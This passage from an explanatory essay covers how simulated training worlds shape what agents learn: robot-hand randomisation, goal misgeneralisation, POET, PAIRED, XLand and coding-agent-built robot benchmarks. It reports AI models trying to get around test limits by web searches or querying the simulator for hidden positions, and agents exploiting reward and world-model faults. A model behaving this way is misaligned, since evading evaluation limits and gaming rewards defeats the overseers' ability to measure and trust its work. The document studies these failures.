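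Memory again let the policy adjust during a trial. In 10,000 simulated trials, the first flip took about 1.6 seconds longer than later ones, which settled at around 4 seconds. When the team erased the policy's memory partway through, the next flip took longer, and then the times fell again. When they disabled a joint, failures rose sharply, then gradually declined. The real hand could still turn the cube in a rubber glove or with some fingers tied together, although the team didn't measure how often it succeeded.

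### The cost of too much variation

Learning to turn the block took about 3 years of simulated experience without randomisation and about 100 years with it. Randomisation increased the training time on OpenAI's computers from an hour and a half to 50 hours. Training on the Rubik's cube used about 13,000 simulated years.

When Akkaya and colleagues trained new policies on fixed randomization ranges, the policies with wider ranges took longer to learn, and gradually widening the ranges worked better than any fixed range. They suspect that on a hard enough task, a policy that starts with very wide ranges would never learn, because it would almost never succeed by chance.

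A policy can also become too cautious, for example by gripping an object twice as hard as it needs to. *ASAP* (Gao, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) gives this as a reason not to rely on randomisation for agile movement, but it cites earlier work for the claim and doesn't measure the effect on its own robot.

Randomisation can still help when the body changes. *Cross-Embodiment Robot Manipulation via a Unified Hand Action Space* (2026) tests policies on robot hands that they didn't train on. Randomisation raised the success rate with a Shadow hand from 80.1% to 85.7%, and the average number of consecutive reorientations from 3.6 to 4.4.

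### Correcting the simulator with recordings from the robot

A designer can instead make the simulation more like the real machine. The usual method, system identification, adjusts quantities such as masses and motor strengths until the simulated motion matches recordings of the real one. It can't correct an error that none of those quantities describes.

Gao and colleagues train a neural network to correct the simulator. Their robot, the Unitree G1, is a 1.35-metre humanoid that learns to copy movements from videos of people. They first train a policy in simulation, with some basic randomisation, and record what happens when the real robot uses it. Then they put the simulated robot in a recorded state and give it the recorded action. It usually ends up somewhere slightly different from the real robot, so a second network learns to alter the action until the two agree:

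next state = simulator(state, action + correction)

If the simulated motors are too strong, for example, the network learns to weaken the leg movements, so a jump that the real robot can't make also fails in simulation. The team then freezes this correction and trains the original policy further in the corrected simulator. The finished policy runs on the robot without the correction, because the real motors already have the weakness that the correction imitated.

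The team first tested this with a second simulator, Isaac Sim, as a stand-in for the real world. When they replayed one-second recordings from Isaac Sim in the training simulator, the robot's body parts ended up an average of 81 millimetres from their recorded positions. System identification reduced the error only to 78 millimetres, while the learned correction reduced it to 38.

On the real robot, the tracking error fell from 61.2 to 50.2 millimetres for a kick, and from 159 to 112 millimetres for a one-legged balancing pose that was not in the correction data. This suggests the network learned something about the robot's ankles, not just the recorded movements. But the team compared the corrected policy only with the uncorrected one on the real robot, so the result doesn't show whether the correction works better there than system identification or wider randomisation.

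Recording the data overheated motors and broke two robots. The team estimated that a correction for all 23 joints would take more than 400 recorded clips, so they collected 100 and corrected only the four ankle joints. A correction also depends on movements that the first policy can already perform, so it may be wrong for a strategy that uses the body very differently.

Companies are starting to automate this kind of calibration. *Practice Makes Precise* (Docca, 2026) describes how MicroAGI uses agents to build and calibrate simulations in Isaac Lab 3.0 and Newton, where a robot arm learns to swap Ethernet cables. The article is NVIDIA's own account of a partner's work, not a test of whether the skill transfers to a real robot.

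### The coin at the end of the level

More accurate physics does not reduce goal misgeneralisation. Langosco, Koch and colleagues demonstrated the problem in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), using CoinRun, a two-dimensional platform game. The agent starts on the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward of 10 for reaching a coin. The team trained it with PPO on 100,000 generated levels, all with the coin at the far right, next to a wall. When they then put the coin in random places, the agent still handled the obstacles well, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

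The agent often picked up the moved coin anyway, because the coin lay in its path. In a later repetition, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, and a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The paper suggests that the small difference could come from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava, since it didn't seek out the coin and kept moving to the right after passing it. A designer who looked only at the success rate might conclude that the agent sought the coin a little more than half the time.

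The reward was correct throughout. The difficulty is that a second reward, R′, which pays for reaching the right-hand end, would have given the same numbers in every training level:

R(s, a) = R′(s, a) for every state s and action a that can occur in training

Every policy therefore has the same return under both rewards, so training on those levels cannot distinguish the two, however long it lasts. The learning algorithm and the network determine which one the agent pursues. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to favour whatever is simpler to recognise or gives more frequent feedback.

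Even two parts of the same system can learn different substitutes for the intended goal. When the team made the end wall passable, the agent walked straight through it in all 114 cases where it got that far, because its policy had learned to go right. Its value function had learned to predict reward at the wall, so it gave its highest estimates just before the wall and hardly reacted to the coin.

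The team trained an agent to find a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. Whether that was a mistake depends on whether the designer meant "yellow" or "line", and the training reward was consistent with both.

### Following a partner who is wrong

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes a case in which the problem arose without anyone setting out to produce it. An agent in a three-dimensional world had to visit coloured spheres in an order that changed between episodes, gaining reward for each correct sphere and losing it for each wrong one. A partner that knew the order was sometimes present for part of an episode, and the agent learned to follow it and remember the route.

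The researchers then replaced the partner with one that visited the spheres in the wrong order. The agent kept following it and losing reward, and scored far lower than a policy that moved at random. The agent's observations included its past reward, so it had the information it needed to detect the problem. But the partner had always been right in training, so the agent had never needed to learn when to stop following.

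The same agent failed differently when the researchers turned its view upside down. It got stuck near the top of the map and lost little reward. An agent that loses its skill often achieves nothing, but one that stays skilled while pursuing the wrong goal can do a lot of damage.

Shah and colleagues use "goal" for any task that an agent's behaviour fits well, and don't claim that the network contains a goal or a wish. They also require that the agent could quickly learn the intended task in the new setting, to exclude cases where it lacks the skill.

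### What a designer can exclude

Varying the training world can keep an agent from learning a substitute goal if pursuing that goal loses reward often enough to affect training. In CoinRun, placing the coin randomly in 2% of training levels greatly improved the results. If an agent that ignores the coin still hits it in about half of those levels, it loses only about 1% of its total reward, yet that was enough to change what it learned.

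The amount needed varies, however. In another maze, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach cheese in the top right corner, then spread the cheese over a gradually larger area. The agent kept using the corner as a guide until the area was quite large. Shah and colleagues trained an agent to collect apples while avoiding monsters, which it could destroy by picking up shields. After training on 25-step episodes, when monsters were almost always around, it kept collecting shields in longer episodes even after the monsters were gone. Agents trained on 100-step episodes didn't have this problem. The shorter episodes had contained some evidence that only apples brought reward, but relying on shields had reduced the agent's reward too little for it to learn not to.

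A program that varies ten features independently breaks the link between the goal and each of them at once, so a designer doesn't have to try every combination. The hard part is knowing which features to vary. OpenAI's program could widen the range of friction values as far as the policy could handle, but it couldn't add a screw hole that nobody had put in the model. Shah and colleagues point out that every training world has countless features that never change, and that a designer can't anticipate all the ones that will matter later.

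Their examples are also weak evidence of how common goal misgeneralisation is, because they designed many of them to produce it. They suggest measuring how common it is by taking features that stayed fixed in training, changing them in tests, and counting how many of the changes make an agent pursue the wrong goal.

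## Can an environment keep setting new problems without the designer?

In hide-and-seek, each team's new problems came from the other team. A designer can also write a program that generates new environments. Domain randomisation is a simple case. OpenAI's automatic version for the robot hand widened its ranges as the policy improved, but it only varied the simulation's parameters within one task. More advanced generators produce new terrain, goals or rules, and choose among them according to what the agent can currently do.

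### POET: obstacle courses that change with the walkers

*Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2019) generates obstacle courses for a two-legged walker in a two-dimensional world. A few numbers describe each course: the ground roughness, the number of stairs, and the ranges for gap width, stump height and stair height. The walker earns reward mainly for moving forward and loses 100 points for falling. It solves a course by reaching the far end with a score of at least 230.

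1. POET starts with one flat course and one untrained walker.
2. It trains each walker on its own course.
3. Once a walker scores 200 or more, its course can have "children". POET copies the course and changes some of its numbers by a small amount.
4. POET discards a child course as too hard if the current walker scores below 50 on it, and as too easy if the walker scores above 300. It gives priority to courses unlike those it already has.
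5. From time to time, it tries out walkers on each other's courses. A walker that beats the resident replaces it.
6. When the number of courses exceeds a limit (20 in the main experiment), POET removes the oldest.

The last two rules let POET use skills learned on unexpected courses. In one run, a walker on flat ground had learned to shuffle along in a crouch. POET created a new version of its course with small stumps, where a copy of the walker kept stumbling until it learned to stand up and jump. POET then moved the upright walker back to the flat course, where it scored 349, compared with 309 for the crouching walker after the same amount of training.

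In each run, POET made roughly 19,000 attempts to replace a walker, and about half succeeded. When Wang and colleagues switched transfers off, POET produced and solved no courses in the hardest category, which combined wide gaps, high stumps and very rough ground.

The team also trained new walkers directly on some of POET's courses. On three of them, the best scores from five attempts were 17.9, 39.6 and 13.6. The walkers had learned to stop in front of the obstacles, because standing still avoids the penalty for falling. Training on a sequence of gradually harder courses worked better but usually failed on the two highest difficulty levels.

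These comparisons favour POET somewhat. POET had already solved every target course, so the test couldn't reveal courses that only the other methods could solve. The gradual sequence also had a computing budget based only on the line of courses that led to each target, which left out the computation POET used on other branches. The experiment without transfers is better evidence that following many paths at once helps.

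### PAIRED: rewarding a generator for regret

People chose POET's limits of 50 and 300. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) proposed PAIRED, which adjusts the difficulty by comparing two agents, in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*. The protagonist is the agent the designer wants to train, and the antagonist is a second learner. A third learner, the adversary, builds the levels. In the main experiment, it places the agent, the goal and then the obstacles one at a time in a grid world.

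Both agents play the same level, and the program calculates:

regret = antagonist's return − protagonist's return

The adversary and the antagonist learn to increase this number, while the protagonist learns to reduce it. In practice, the program calculates it from the antagonist's best attempt and the protagonist's average.

Suppose an agent receives a reward of 1 for reaching the goal, minus 0.01 for every step taken, and 0 for failing. Early in training, the protagonist can cross an open room but can't get around a wall.

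| Level | Antagonist | Protagonist | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| open room, 5 steps | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 |
| one wall, 10 steps | 0.90 | 0 | 0.90 |
| long maze, 40 steps | 0.60 | 0 | 0.60 |
| goal walled in on all sides | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An adversary rewarded only when the protagonist fails would do equally well with any of the last three levels, and it could keep using the walled-in goal forever. Rewarding it for regret makes the single wall its best choice, because that is the easiest level the protagonist fails and the antagonist scores higher there than in the maze. Once the protagonist can get around the wall as well as the antagonist, regret on that level drops to zero and the maze becomes the best choice.

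If neither the protagonist nor the antagonist can solve a maze, the measured regret is zero, so the adversary gets no reward for building it, even if a better agent could solve it. True regret compares the protagonist with the best possible policy, which isn't available. Dennis and colleagues prove that the protagonist minimises its worst-case regret if all three learners reach an equilibrium in which the antagonist and adversary jointly make their best response to the protagonist. They acknowledge that training several agents together may not converge.

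The team tested the protagonists on human-designed mazes that had not appeared in training. Agents trained with PAIRED solved one labyrinth in 40% of trials and a harder maze in 18%. Agents trained by an adversary rewarded only for their failure succeeded in 10% and 0%, and agents trained on randomly placed blocks solved neither. These success rates are low, but no one had given the generator a definition of a maze. In a MuJoCo test, the adversary applied disruptive forces to the joints of a one-legged hopper. An adversary rewarded for failure drove the hopper's reward to zero once the team removed the limits on its strength, while PAIRED's adversary kept the task solvable.

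### XLand: a language for goals

POET and PAIRED vary the layout but not the goal. XLand, which DeepMind built with the Unity game engine, varies both. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) describes a task as a combination of a world, a game and the policies of any other players.

A program assembles each world from floor tiles at different heights, joined by ramps. It adds movable cubes, spheres, pyramids and slabs in black, purple or yellow. Each player has one of two gadgets. One freezes an object in place for five seconds, and the other removes an object or player for three seconds, then returns it to its starting point.

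A **game** gives each player a goal, built from about 200 simple statements such as "I am holding the yellow sphere" or "the black cube is on the red floor". Most use one of four relations (near, on, seeing, holding) or its negation. A goal joins them with "and" and "or":

(hold purple sphere AND near yellow sphere) OR (see opponent AND near yellow sphere)

The player earns a reward of 1 at every step where its goal is true and 0 otherwise, for 900 steps (two minutes of play). It observes a first-person image and its own goal, but not the other players' goals or its reward. Two short goals define hide-and-seek in this language. One player must see the opponent, and the other must not be seen.

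Stooke and colleagues estimate that a world of nine by nine tiles has more than 10¹⁶ possible layouts. There are more than 10³⁷ two-player games with three options of three statements each, if each statement can be satisfied independently. One agent processes about 50,000 steps per second in training, so it would need more than 10²⁷ years to play each of those games once.

### Choosing which tasks to train on

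Most of these tasks teach an untrained agent nothing. Before training on a task, XLand's program therefore runs ten test episodes with the agent and ten with a player that acts at random. It accepts the task only if all of these hold:

- The agent rarely gets a high score, so the task isn't too easy.
- The agent usually beats the random player, so the task isn't too hard.
- The random player does badly, so the task requires some skill.

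One possible set of thresholds accepts a task if the agent beats the random player by more than 2 points in every test episode but never scores above 450 out of 900. The right thresholds change as the agent improves, so the team trained several agents at once, each with its own thresholds. When one agent was clearly better than another across a range of tasks, the program replaced the weaker agent's network and thresholds with the better agent's, making small changes.

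Training ran for five generations, and each one after the first began by imitating the best agent of the previous generation. In the first two generations, the agent earned reward for alternately making its goal true and making it false. Later generations used the normal reward, which discourages exploration when an agent happens to start in a rewarding state, because touching anything risks losing reward.

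### What the XLand agents could do

The main test used 1,678 combinations of world and game that the agent had not trained on, each with seven different partners or opponents. The final agent earned some reward in 95% of these tasks, which is a low bar because one rewarded step out of 900 is enough. According to Stooke and colleagues, the rest were impossible even for a person, one of them because a rare physics bug put an object out of reach. On 42 tasks written by people, including versions of hide-and-seek and capture the flag, the agent averaged 585 points, or 65% of the theoretical maximum.

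Some of the behaviour was inventive. In one task, the agent had to reach a pyramid on a higher floor without a ramp, a situation that the training generator could not produce. It threw objects around until a slab landed leaning against the upper floor, then froze the slab and walked up it. Stooke and colleagues say the agent may have been looking for a ramp, or may have learned to disturb its surroundings whenever it was stuck. In another task, the agent rearranged three cubes for about 50 seconds until it found the required order, then left them alone, although it could not observe its reward.

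Another task rewarded the agent while a sphere was neither at the bottom of a slope nor held by the agent. The best agent from the fourth generation repeatedly picked up the sphere and dropped it, collecting reward during each fall. The fifth-generation agent threw the sphere up the slope and blocked its way down, often by pinning the sphere against a wall with its body. Both strategies satisfied the written goal, although the first looks like an exploit and the second looks like what the designers had in mind.

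The agent's failures show the generator's influence more clearly. When an object lay across a chasm, the agent fell in and got stuck. No training world had contained a place it couldn't escape, so it had never had a reason to avoid one. It also failed when it needed to build several ramps, and it didn't work out that it could lead a following player to a particular floor. After 30 minutes of further training on an easier version of that last task, it could lead the player there reliably.

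### AdA: rules the agent has to discover

Objects in XLand always behaved the same way. In *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team (2023) added rules that change how objects behave. A rule might replace a yellow sphere and a black cube with a purple cube when the two come near each other. The program can hide all or part of a rule, so the agent has to experiment to discover it. The team estimates that there are more than 10⁴⁰ possible tasks.

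The agent, AdA, gets several attempts at each task and keeps its memory when the world resets between them. Its network stays fixed during a test, so any improvement has to come from what it remembers. The best version of the program chooses training tasks by keeping an archive of those with the highest estimated regret.

AdA improved with more attempts on over 80% of 1,000 new tasks. On 30 tasks that people had written, it improved about as quickly as human players, although the players complained of lag, which may have lowered their scores. AdA typically tried different combinations of objects until one worked, then repeated the solution more efficiently.

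The team also varied the generator's output directly. Agents trained on a pool of 25 billion tasks did better on new tasks than agents trained on a pool of 200 million, and the difference was greater for the larger network. A larger network helped less on a pool of simpler worlds than on an equally large pool of more complex ones. People solved one task that AdA did not, which required using one object as a tool to move another, and such tool use is extremely rare in XLand.

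*Kinetix* (2024) trains general agents for physics-based control on two-dimensional tasks that a program builds from simple shapes, joints and motors. The goal is always to make a green shape touch a blue one while keeping the green shape away from red ones. The machine the agent controls can differ completely from task to task, so most of the variety comes from the bodies and the physics, not the reward.

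The 2026 system by Liu and David works only in a grid world, but it clearly shows what people still supply. An expert defines the tile types, a first environment, the permitted changes, the constraints and a measure of diversity. A search program then uses these to generate a varied family of environments.

### Is a simple reward in a rich world enough?

In "Reward Is Enough" (2021), David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton argue that maximising reward in a complex environment could be enough to produce intelligence and all its associated abilities. For example, a kitchen robot rewarded only for cleanliness would have to recognise dirty utensils, handle them and remember where they belong. It might also benefit from persuading children to make less mess. The robot would not need separate rewards for vision, memory or social skill, because all of them would help it keep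 the kitchen clean.

Critics can reply that the kitchen mostly determines what the robot learns. In a simulation, someone has to put in the utensils, the children and the ways they respond. If a simulated child never reacts to anything the robot does, the robot will not learn persuasion, whatever its reward. On this view, the design problem remains but moves from the reward to the environment.

XLand supports part of Silver's argument. Its agents learned to build ramps from slabs and to rearrange objects by trial and error, though no goal specified either behaviour, because both sometimes helped. AdA's experimentation offers similar support. But neither project used one simple reward, since every XLand goal defines its own. Kinetix uses a single goal for all its tasks, so it is closer to the case Silver and his co-authors describe.

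A reward and a huge variety of tasks may not be enough in practice. In XLand, Stooke and colleagues found that ordinary reinforcement learning on a fixed mixture of tasks did not succeed. In later generations, removing the program that selected tasks lowered the agent's score on its weaker tasks by about 65%. Early agents learned nothing useful when the team removed both that program and the temporary reward for changing the world. These results don't refute Silver and his co-authors, who make no promise about how much experience an agent would need. But when a designer has limited computing power, the choice and order of tasks can determine whether the agent learns anything.

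Wang and colleagues object more directly to a fixed reward. They argue that no amount of competition in a fixed task, such as pushing an opponent off a pedestal, will lead to an AI that writes poetry or invents mathematics. In their view, the environment and eventually the reward must change too. POET doesn't test changing the reward, because all its courses use the same one.

### How new can a generated world be?

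Supporters of open-endedness want a process that keeps producing new and more complex problems for as long as it runs. They take natural evolution as their model, since it produced both tall trees and the giraffes that eat from them. Wang and colleagues argue that the steps towards a difficult skill are often impossible to predict, so a program that explores many directions may get further than a person who plans a route. The walker that learned to stand up on another course is a small example.

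The opposing argument is that a generator can only combine the parts it has. Liu and David say that in their own system, the first environment and the permitted changes determine every environment the search can reach. In their example, a fire engine crosses a forest of 16 tiles, where the start, the goal and a water source stay fixed. If each of the other 13 tiles can be road, vegetation or fire, the generator can make at most 3¹³, or about 1.6 million, forests, none of which will contain a bridge.

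POET has such a limit too. The upper end of its range for gap widths starts at 0.8 and rises by 0.4 at a time, so it reaches its maximum of 10 after 23 increases. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the difficulty can eventually "max out", and that the walker's fixed body also limits which obstacles it can cross. They suggest replacing the list of numbers with a network that can draw arbitrarily complex terrain, and letting the body and reward change as well. The follow-up paper, *Enhanced POET* (2020), describes the original as a foundation that still has difficulty balancing creativity with optimisation.

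XLand has far too many tasks to exhaust, but their number is a poor measure of novelty. For example, with three object colours, a goal that mentions all of them has six versions that differ only in which colour goes where. The tests on new tasks also used the same tiles, objects and relations as training. These tests are good evidence that agents can handle new combinations, but much weaker evidence that agents can handle something the generator cannot express, as the chasm illustrates.

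A limited set of parts can still produce strategies that nobody expects. In hide-and-seek, for example, agents learned box surfing with only boxes, ramps and walls. Supporters can therefore accept that the parts limit which worlds appear and still expect surprising behaviour for a long time. Other learning agents help because their behaviour isn't one of the parts the designer chose. AdA's developers suggest that settings with many agents may be particularly important for this reason. None of these experiments ran long enough, or with a broad enough set of parts, to show that novelty can continue without limit. Generators that write environments as program code can draw on a much larger set of parts.

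## What is left to the designer when software writes or generates the world?

XLand's generator could only rearrange parts that people had built. Researchers now hand much more of the work to coding agents, which are language models that write and run programs. These agents build the scene, set its physics and write the verifier, the program that checks whether a robot has done its task. Other researchers replace the simulation code with a neural network trained to predict what an embodied agent will see next.

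### Twenty-five simulations from coding agents

The football and fish-filleting tasks described earlier come from Gym-Anything for Robotics, which Aggarwal and Welleck released in October 2026. Older systems mostly used language models to write tasks and scenes for an existing physics engine. In Gym-Anything for Robotics, the agents also write physics that the engine lacks. In their wine-pouring simulation, for example, trapped air makes the bottle glug.

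Software even helped decide what to simulate. A language model took tasks from US data on jobs and everyday activities and broke them down into physical actions, such as threading a bolt. An optimisation program then chose 120 groups of actions that cover the most valuable work, and the agents have built simulations for 25 of those groups.

People wrote the ten criteria that every simulation has to meet:

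- **Realism:** the physics is accurate enough for the job, the scene looks real, the tasks resemble real work, and values such as mass and friction come from documented sources where these exist.
- **Dynamics:** objects and liquids move believably, and the robot can physically perform every interaction that a task needs.
- **Practical use:** the simulation runs fast enough, users can change its robot and scene, and a report cites the sources behind it.
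- **Resistance to exploits:** no sequence of permitted robot actions produces invalid numbers or impossible motion.

One agent researches the activity, builds the simulation and collects evidence such as videos and measurements. It then receives a fixed message that its work is worse than the team's best simulations. The message includes no explanation, so the agent has to find the weaknesses itself. Next, four audit agents each check one group of criteria by reading the code and rerunning experiments, then report faults for the first agent to repair. The process runs for three rounds, with new auditors in each. All the agents are copies of Claude Opus 5.5.

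Another agent then writes the tasks and verifiers, and six auditors check them. The agent may not alter the physics to make a task easier. In one task, a humanoid has to copy a diagram of the Golden Gate Bridge onto a whiteboard. The verifier requires at least 90% coverage of each of 12 elements, no more than one square centimetre of stray ink, and a position within 30 millimetres of the reference.

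The result is RoboWorld, a collection of 200 tasks, with 25 reserved for testing. Three leading models had three hours for each test task and completed none of them. Their average rewards were between 0.002 and 0.06 out of 1.

### Ten thousand environments from robot videos

In *RoboUniverse-10K*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) started from recordings of real robots. A coding agent watches a video, writes an instruction for the task and rebuilds the scene in Isaac Sim, using image tools to estimate the outlines and distances of objects. It also writes a verifier and a reference program that performs the task.

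A separate agent audits the result by comparing the simulation with the video and replaying the reference program's commands after a reset. It also tests whether the verifier rejects failures and accepts valid alternative solutions. It looks in particular for false successes, such as an object that passes through a wall, jumps to its goal or stays there only for a moment.

This process produced 10,807 environments, and the team kept 500 of them for testing. A model controls the robot by writing programs, and receives only camera images and joint measurements. It can't read the objects' true positions, the verifier's code or its own score, and it gets one attempt. GPT-6.2 Astra did best, completing 85.8% of the test tasks.

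Some models tried to get around these limits. The seven weakest did so in 11.4% of their episodes, for example by searching the web for a task's name or querying the simulator's server for object positions. None of them obtained hidden information.

### Why one test gives 0% and the other 85.8%

Two models took both tests, so the gap can't come only from testing different models.

| Model | RoboUniverse test | RoboWorld test | RoboWorld, easier tasks |
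|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 85.8% | – | – |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 76.8% | 0% | 32% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 54.6% | 0% | 24% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | – | 0% | 12% |

The models ran at a higher reasoning setting on RoboUniverse, but the tasks differ far more than the settings. Most RoboUniverse tasks are short, such as putting a lid on a container, while RoboWorld's tasks include welding, forklift driving and other long jobs with many requirements. If a robot had an independent 80% chance of drawing each element of the bridge well enough, it would get all 12 right in about 7% of attempts.

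The two teams also had different rules for accepting a task. Liu and colleagues kept an environment only if the reference program could complete the task. Aggarwal and Welleck wanted tasks that current models could not solve, so they required only a separate demonstration of each interaction, and allowed "phantom forces" that no robot supplied. On the whiteboard, one such force pulled the cap off a marker and another pressed the markers along all 34 strokes. This shows that the markers can make the lines, but not that the humanoid can draw the whole bridge. Some of the tasks behind a 0% score may therefore be impossible to complete.

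Aggarwal and Welleck partly controlled difficulty by having their task-writing agent aim for tasks that Opus 5.5 would complete 0%, 50% or 100% of the time. A benchmark score therefore depends on how many tasks of each difficulty the test includes, as well as on the model's skill.

Success also depends on the tolerances set in the verifier. In one RoboUniverse task, GPT-6.2 Astra left a lid 6 millimetres off centre and tilted by 5.6 degrees. The attempt failed because the limits were 2 millimetres and 4 degrees, although the camera image looked almost the same as that of a successful attempt. Looser limits would have raised the score without any change in the robot's behaviour. A person chooses such limits in most hand-built environments, but here an agent wrote them and human experts approved them.

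### Do the audits catch faults?

Aggarwal and Welleck report that the audits caught errors in basic physics as well as the exploitable defects described earlier. In the welding simulation, the physics engine moved a loose bracket but the heat calculation kept a copy in the old position, so the torch welded a bracket that was no longer there. In another simulation, sauce leaked through the steel wall of a pan. The builder repaired both faults in the next round.

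Auditors of a labelling task found that its verifier rejected good work whenever the part had moved more than 50 millimetres, a limit that was not in the instructions. Such a fault could teach an agent to hold the part unnecessarily still.

Audits also miss faults. The team found collision shapes that had passed an audit and appeared in images but did not affect anything that touched them. The team added a rule to the agents' shared notes that a part counts as present only after a physical test shows it acting on another body.

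Nobody has measured what share of faults remains. If each of three rounds of checking independently missed half of them, one in eight would survive. But copies of the same model may overlook the same faults, in which case extra rounds would help much less. The team's comparison with older simulators has a similar weakness, because Opus 5.5 both built the new simulations and judged them, preferring their physics in 76% of blind comparisons.

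Liu and colleagues don't say how many faults their audit agent found. Ten human experts later checked all 500 test tasks and sent faulty ones back for revision. The number they sent back would directly measure what the automated audit had missed, but the paper doesn't give it. The experts did not check the 10,307 training environments. If an agent could fool the verifier in only 1% of these, that would be about 100 environments.

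Hiding the verifier stops a model from reading the success conditions, but reinforcement learning can still discover a fault from the reward alone. Sims's creatures found faults without ever reading the code that scored them. Neither team reports a reinforcement-learning run in its environments, so these simulations have not yet been tested with the kind of search that found so many earlier exploits.

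Speed may limit such tests. Aggarwal and Welleck's auditors accept a simulation that runs up to 200 times slower than real time. OpenAI's robot hand needed roughly 100 simulated years to learn to turn a block. At that slowest speed, the same training would take two years with 10,000 copies of the simulation running in parallel.

### Strategies that come from a teacher

Both teams instead trained smaller models on examples. Liu and colleagues recorded about 17,000 attempts by GPT-6 Astra and used them to fine-tune Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a much smaller model. Its success rate on the test tasks rose from 0.8% to 21.2%. The rate rose from 2.0% to 40.5% on tasks using one arm, but only from 0% to 8.3% on tasks using two.

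Fine-tuning also changed the small model's approach. In a sample of one-armed tasks that it solved only after fine-tuning, it began all 22 attempts by working out how the arm's joints move its hand, compared with 3 of 21 before fine-tuning. It then moved in small steps, corrected itself from the camera images and checked the result before finishing. It used the same approach in three other sets of simulated tasks, and to draw a logo with a real robot arm. The small model learned this procedure from recordings of a stronger model, without being rewarded for it, so the designers influenced the strategy through their choice of teacher.

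A teacher can change an agent's strategy with one sentence of advice. In Aggarwal and Welleck's towel-folding task, GPT-6 Astra tried for more than four hours to hold the towel with both grippers. Another copy, acting as a teacher with access to the simulator's hidden state, suggested folding the towel in stages with one gripper so that the table carried most of the weight. The first copy followed the advice and succeeded about 40 minutes later, with the same objects, physics and verifier.

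Across 11 simulations, Opus 5.5 averaged a reward of 0.29 on its first attempt with hints from a coach of this kind, and 0.14 without them. With pretrained models, the same environment can therefore produce different strategies depending on what the model learned in pretraining and what advice it receives.

### What people still specify

In RoboUniverse, people wrote general rules for the building agent instead of planning each scene. The agent could choose the objects, materials and robot movements, but could not attach an object to the robot's hand, move it by script or shrink its collision shape to make the task easier. It then filled in details such as mass and friction.

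The source video supplies only some of those details, such as where a microwave stands and which way its door opens. Liu and colleagues say their simulations don't model appliances like this well, because latch resistance and hinge friction are difficult to recover from video.

Commercial developers work similarly. NVIDIA's *Into the Omniverse* (2026) describes people who direct agents in ordinary language, review the results and ask for changes. In one example, a product manager had GPT-6 Astra model a car suspension, then used the simulation to redesign a wrench so it could reach the bolts.

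*ReGen* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reverses the usual order by starting with a behaviour and having a language model propose situations that could explain it. If a car changes lanes, the program might add an ambulance behind it or debris ahead. Its users supply the behaviour and a database of objects, and the program can use only those objects.

The simulator also limits the result. For the behaviour of turning on a tap, the language model proposed the task of thawing frozen vegetables. The simulator couldn't model temperature, so the program just put the vegetables in the scene. A generated scene can therefore contain the right objects for a task but lack the physics the task requires.

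### Learning inside a network's predictions

A world model is a neural network that predicts what happens next. It can replace the simulation entirely, so that an agent acts in the predicted world and learns from it. Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) tried this in *World Models* with a task from the video game Doom, in which the player has to dodge monsters' fireballs.

They recorded 10,000 episodes of random play. One network learned to compress each image into 64 numbers. Another took those numbers and the player's action, and learned to predict the next 64 numbers and whether the player would die. A small controller then practised only inside these predictions. It earned one point for each step it survived, up to 2,100.

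The predicting network gives probabilities for several possible futures, and the program draws one at random. A setting called temperature, τ, controls how often it draws the less likely ones. Suppose the network gives a 10% chance that a monster will fire. With two possible outcomes, the adjusted chance is:

chance of firing = 0.1^(1/τ) / (0.1^(1/τ) + 0.9^(1/τ))

At a temperature of 1 the chance stays at 10%. At 1.15 it rises to about 13%, and at 0.5 it falls to about 1%. At 0.1 it is less than one in a billion, so the monster practically never fires. (The real network has more than two outcomes, and the temperature also changes how much each one varies.)

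| Temperature | Average score in the world model | Average score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

At the two lowest temperatures, the controller survived almost to the end in the predicted game, but did slightly worse in the real one than random play, which averaged 210. In an early version, it had found ways of moving that kept the predicted monsters from firing, and it could make fireballs disappear as they formed. No programmer had written a rule that a player's movements can put out a fireball; the controller had learned to trigger an error in the network's predictions, much as other agents exploit physics engines.

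The controller could also read the predicting network's internal memory. Ha and Schmidhuber point out that this is like giving a player access to the game engine's internal state, which makes it easier to find ways to manipulate the game.

A higher temperature made those tricks unreliable, much as domain randomisation can make exploits of a physics engine unreliable. Too much randomness made the predicted game so hard that the controller learned less. The table shows that a temperature of 1.15 worked best, but the researchers had to test the controllers in the real game to find this out, because scores inside the world model were highest at 0.1.

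### From recorded games to worlds made on request

Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap's *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025) applied the idea to Minecraft with an agent called Dreamer 4. Its world model learned from about 2,500 hours of recorded human play. The agent first learned to imitate the players, then improved by reinforcement learning inside the model, without practising in the actual game. When tested in the game, it obtained a diamond in only 0.7% of episodes, a task that can take more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions. It reached an iron pickaxe, an earlier step, in 29%.

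The designers still chose the recordings, the tasks to reward and the controls. They also penalised the agent for departing too far from human behaviour during reinforcement learning. This penalty probably helps prevent exploits, because the world model should be most accurate in situations that human players often reached. It also makes the agent less likely to discover a strategy that no player had used.

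Google DeepMind's Genie 3, announced in August 2025, creates a world from a written prompt that a user can move around in at 24 frames per second. Further prompts can change the weather or add objects. DeepMind said the worlds stayed consistent for a few minutes, agents could perform only a limited range of actions, and interactions between several agents were still difficult to model. Each of these limits would make a game of hide-and-seek difficult to simulate. Project Genie, a prototype that Google opened to some subscribers in January 2026, limited each generated world to 60 seconds.

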